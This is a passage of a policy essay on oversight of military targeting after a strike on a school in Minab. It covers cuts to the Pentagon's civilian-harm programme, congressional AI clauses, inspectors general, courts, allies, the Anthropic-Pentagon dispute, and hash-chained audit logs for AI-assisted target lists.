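The United States has tried to make some of these safeguards permanent. Just Security recounts that the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022, after press investigations into botched strikes in Afghanistan and Syria. The plan set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be finished by September 2025. A Pentagon instruction of December 2023 turned the plan's aims into standing policy. Congress also passed a law requiring the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, to gather lessons from past strikes and lend experts to the commands.

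### What the staff did before a strike

Work under the plan included the civilian-harm review that the Minab target never got. The plan also called for red teams to guard against mistaken identification, sometimes as a fixed step in the targeting process. The Army reopened a school to train the teams and held the first course in autumn 2023. The Joint Special Operations Command wrote its own training on cognitive bias and made it part of mission rehearsals.

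Nobody appears to have published how many wrong targets these people caught. The Government Accountability Office recommended in 2024 that the Pentagon set goals and measures for the plan's effect, but the Pentagon disagreed. When new leaders proposed cuts a year later, there was no catch rate to cite in the programme's defence.

### Cuts without an announced decision

In February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing the Center or shrinking it drastically. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the instruction. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders for their views, and senior officers advised him to keep the programme, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026).

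The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026. The programme had shrunk anyway. An official at one command said it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and duties by March 2025, weeks after the proposals. Another didn't want to spend money on something that might soon change. The Army stopped paying for the red-team instructors and for a database of civilian-harm incidents, and the senior committee in charge stopped meeting.

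The Intercept (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said his team went from ten people to one. The Center fell from about 40 staff to nine. Press accounts put the whole programme at about 200 posts and the reduction at some 90%, but that total is less well documented than the figures for the two offices. Defense One reported in August 2026 that the backlash might partly reverse the cuts.

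The plan had problems before the cuts. Most of the offices involved struggled to hire qualified people, and the committee didn't settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. The main text of the inspector general's review describes the database as on track for October 2025, but according to an appendix, user testing had found it unusable. None of the 11 objectives was fully met by the deadline. The Center's former chief of harm assessments nevertheless called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage from the cuts, according to The Intercept (2026).

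The inspector general sent the Pentagon a draft on 30 September 2025, five months before the Minab strike. In the final version, published on 13 May 2026, military officials warn that losing these staff raised the risk of civilian deaths and failed strikes.

### What the law preserved

Two laws supported the programme. One requires the defense secretary to operate the Center and lists nine purposes for it. The other requires a senior civilian official to oversee a policy on civilian casualties, which must include a way for the public to report them. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the first law, but the law was still in force in September 2026.

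So the law kept the Center open, but with far fewer people. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the inspector general that the department was complying because the Center still had full-time staff, and that appointing the senior official satisfied the second law. The inspector general disagreed, because that official must make sure the policy is carried out and the Center has specific tasks to perform. The database, for example, was meant to serve three of the Center's nine purposes.

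The requirement for a public way to report casualties shows that a legal duty can achieve little without staff. After the US attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian deaths to Southern Command, which covers Latin America, and found that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send the evidence to the Center.

Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told an Army leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. But a duty to have an office and a policy leaves plenty of room to argue about compliance. There would be less room for argument under a law that barred strikes on any fixed target that had not been checked in 90 days, unless a named officer signed a waiver.

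Such a rule would also give commanders their own reason to keep civilian-harm specialists. A command can currently lose these specialists without losing any targets from its list. If unchecked entries locked automatically, cutting the people who recheck them would shrink the list.

### What Congress can compel

Congress can write such a rule into law, tie funding to it, and order officials to testify. The closest it has come is a set of AI clauses in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill.

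The clauses largely follow a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). People would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and shut them down, and the systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, which also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

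The clauses contain no compulsory pause, review date or audit of target lists. It is also unclear whether they would cover systems like Maven, which falls outside Directive 3000.09 because it only recommends targets to a person. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that systems work under realistic conditions, but the administration has asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. In July, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) concluded in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* that important gaps remained in the Senate's efforts.

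The House passed its own version on 22 July. That version would set up a programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme might catch a software fault but miss an outdated record like the one in Minab.

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, and the Senate had not returned to the bill by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, but the bills expire on 3 January 2027. Democrats won both chambers in November, so Reed is in line to chair the committee that would write the Senate's next version. The AI clauses could return in that version even if this bill expires, although the president could veto it.

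The new majority will also be able to compel answers through committee subpoenas. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to the Pentagon to ask whether Maven had helped to select the Minab school, but because they were in the minority, it didn't have to reply. Smith, who is expected to chair the House committee, has said that oversight of the Pentagon will be its top priority and wants to bring back its investigations subcommittee.

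Congress can also use funding to enforce a deadline. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) reports that the Senate bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives. Congress could restrict travel in the same way until it receives the results of a target-list audit. It would also need to fund the auditors, but programmes due to start in fiscal 2027 generally can't begin under the stopgap funding in force until 11 December.

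A smaller change would be to expand the annual report on civilian casualties that the Pentagon must already send Congress. At a September hearing before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a congressional forum that can't pass laws, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed that the Pentagon also disclose whether AI contributed to each incident, according to Military Times. This would require few resources, but the Pentagon would have to know whether AI was involved, and CENTCOM was unable to say whether it had used AI in the 2024 strikes on Iraq and Syria.

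Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to report each waiver of Directive 3000.09, including the weapon concerned, the reason and the expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A similar clause could cover waivers for overdue target entries. For a campaign of 10,000 strikes, though, Congress would learn more from totals by command and reason than from thousands of separate notices.

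### Inspectors general

An inspector general can examine secret files without publishing them, so the office is the most practical outside check on a target list. In May 2026 the DoD Inspector General (2026) announced an evaluation of how Southern Command runs its targeting process.

An inspection can miss wrong targets if inspectors only check whether staff followed the procedure. In May 2021 the office reported that CENTCOM and its subordinate commands had followed the required steps before strikes, though their records of civilian casualties had gaps. The mistaken drone strike in Kabul came three months later. To find such errors, inspectors would have to check whether the targets themselves were correct.

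The inspectors would also need cooperation. During the civilian-harm review, policy officials refused to let them watch a meeting of the senior committee or use the tool that tracked its progress. The law lets the defense secretary go further and block an inspection that involves sensitive operational plans or intelligence if national security requires it, though Congress must be told. A target list would almost certainly fall into one of those categories.

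An inspector general also cannot order anyone to fix a problem. The review recommended a plan for complying with the two civilian-harm laws. Colby disagreed that one was needed, and the recommendation was still unresolved when the report came out. The president can dismiss an inspector general too, as Donald Trump did with the Pentagon's in January 2025.

### Courts

American courts have largely avoided ruling on target lists. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American preacher in Yemen, asked a federal judge to limit the government's power to kill his son. The judge dismissed the case, partly because he thought such military decisions belonged to the elected branches, and a drone strike killed al-Awlaki the following year.

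Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist, got a little further in court. He said he had narrowly survived five strikes in Syria and believed he was on a US kill list. In 2018 a judge let part of his lawsuit proceed, but the government invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows it to withhold evidence that could harm national security, and the case was dismissed. An appeals court later held that he hadn't plausibly shown that the United States had targeted him, which would have been hard to do without seeing the list.

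In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a family's compound in Chora, Afghanistan, in 2007, because the state had not shown what information had led it to treat the compound as a military target. If other courts also expected states to explain their targeting decisions, armed forces would have a strong reason to keep good records, although this ruling came 15 years after the bombing.

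A court that reviewed each target beforehand would be too slow for a campaign of 300 strikes a day. Judges with security clearances could instead approve the rules for review dates and waivers, then examine a sample of strikes afterwards. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court similarly approves the FBI's search rules and receives reports of violations.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

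A supplier can refuse a sale or write limits into its contract. Anthropic, whose Claude model was part of Maven, refused in early 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons and that the law hadn't caught up with AI surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on using the models for any lawful purpose. It said it had no plans for either use, that the law already set limits, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the military operates. It then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Neither limit would have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to help prepare a target list for a person to approve. A supplier could build locks and logs into its software, but a customer who disliked them might buy from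 a competitor.

### Allies

An ally controls its own aircraft, bases and intelligence. In coalition air campaigns, a country often appoints an officer, known as a red card holder, who can refuse to let its aircraft attack a particular target. The refusal binds only that country's forces, so another coalition member may still carry out the strike.

The officer also needs information that doesn't come from the country proposing the target. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosives inside blew up and killed dozens of civilians nearby. The Dutch had a veto but weren't independent enough to catch the mistake. A Dutch commission of inquiry concluded in 2025 that the Netherlands had depended too heavily on American intelligence.

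Allies can also stop sharing information. Britain reportedly did so in 2025 with some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean, because it considered the American strikes on them unlawful. Less drastically, allies could attach conditions to each item they share. An ally that supplied a building's coordinates could set an expiry date for their use, or require a check against a current list of hospitals and schools. It would need access to the user's records to know whether the user had kept to those terms.

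The United States had begun to examine its partners in a similar way. Under the 2022 plan, commands were to assess how willing and able each partner was to avoid harming civilians. The Pentagon didn't finish the standards for these assessments until October 2024, and the inspector general found that the commands wouldn't complete all the assessments on time.

### International texts

Several international bodies have addressed decision-support systems, but none of their recommendations creates a new legal duty. The International Committee of the Red Cross has asked armed forces to use these systems to support human judgement rather than replace it, and to give users the time and information to question the output. The UN General Assembly affirmed in December 2024 that international law applies to military AI and asked states for their views on uses other than autonomous weapons.

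The REAIM summits, intergovernmental meetings on responsible military AI, have produced voluntary texts. About 60 countries endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024, which calls for appropriate human involvement in the use of military AI. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the closing document, and the United States and China were not among them.

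The most specific of these voluntary texts is probably the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It expressly covers decision-support systems, and its measures include methods and data that a state's own defence personnel can audit and training that reduces automation bias. More than 50 countries have endorsed it. An American inspector could use it as a standard, but nobody can take a government to court for ignoring it.

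The rules that bind states come from the older laws of war, which include a duty to verify targets. Among newer AI laws, the European Union's AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes, and the Council of Europe's AI treaty leaves out national defence. The International Criminal Court can prosecute war crimes, but neither the United States nor Iran is a member.

### Should commanders be able to switch a check off?

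Commanders have good reasons to resist rules fixed in advance. A legislator can't foresee every emergency, and the commander has to answer for troops who die while a strike is on hold. An enemy who learns that strikes on a certain kind of site take two days to approve can put launchers there. Elected leaders also have a claim to set military policy. Colby told the inspector general that the Center and the policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. A government that had campaigned on faster operations could make the same argument about review dates.

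However, a check that its users can switch off works only as long as they want it to. This was reportedly true of the database warnings before the Minab strike, and the civilian-protection programme depended just as much on the goodwill of the people it was meant to restrain.

The two views are easier to reconcile if commanders have discretion over individual strikes but not over the system of checks. A commander could release one locked entry that night and give a reason. Lengthening the review period for every entry, or turning off the lock, would require notice to Congress and approval from an office outside the command. This would preserve most of the flexibility that commanders need in battle and protect the checks from a commander who wants a longer list. It would not protect them from a defense secretary, who controls both the command and the outside office. Only Congress could guard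 against that, by writing the lock into law.

Such a law might protect commanders too. The senior officers who advised Hegseth to keep the civilian-protection programme had no power to save it.

### What a log could show

None of these enforcers can do much without records. A log is a record that software makes automatically as people work, so it doesn't depend on what they remember or choose to write down. In the imaginary case of the storehouse that became a clinic, enforcers could use a log to answer several questions.

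| What the log records | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|
| The version of the target record used, and the date of each image and report behind it | Whether staff relied on old information |
| Which files each reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether the checks used different sources, and whether anyone had time to read them |
| What the software displayed, including warnings and other possible explanations | Whether the software hid a doubt or a person passed over it |
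| The software's version and settings | Whether someone had loosened a threshold before the strike |
| Every objection, refusal and waiver, with a name and time | Who could have stopped the strike, and how often such people do |

The third line would show whether Maven's users could see the warnings in the databases, which is one of the main open questions about Minab.

The software has to save its output immediately. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in the input can make some AI systems give very different answers, and that a recommendation can be hard to reconstruct later. An investigator who ran the system again after an update might see "clinic" where the analyst had seen "storehouse".

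A command could keep such a log secret and still make it hard to alter. It would use a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short code. Changing a single letter in the file changes the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the file. Each new entry would get a code based on its own contents and on the code before it:

code for entry n = H(entry n, code for entry n − 1)

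Here H is the hash function. Every evening, the command would give the latest code to the inspector general and to a committee of Congress. They would learn nothing about the targets from it. But if someone later changed entry 412, its code and every code after it would change, so the final code would no longer match the one they received that evening.

This proves only that nobody has changed the log since the deposit. An entry could have been false from the start, or staff could have left a strike out. To find missing strikes, an inspector would compare the log with flight records and the number of weapons used. If pilots attacked 1,000 targets but the log listed 960, the command would have to explain the other 40.

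A log also can't show what a reviewer was thinking, since an image may stay open for ten minutes while the analyst is on the phone. Even a complete log can't establish who was inside the building. Investigators need evidence from the ground for that, such as photographs, hospital records and the names that groups like Airwars collect. They also need an office with enough staff to read it.
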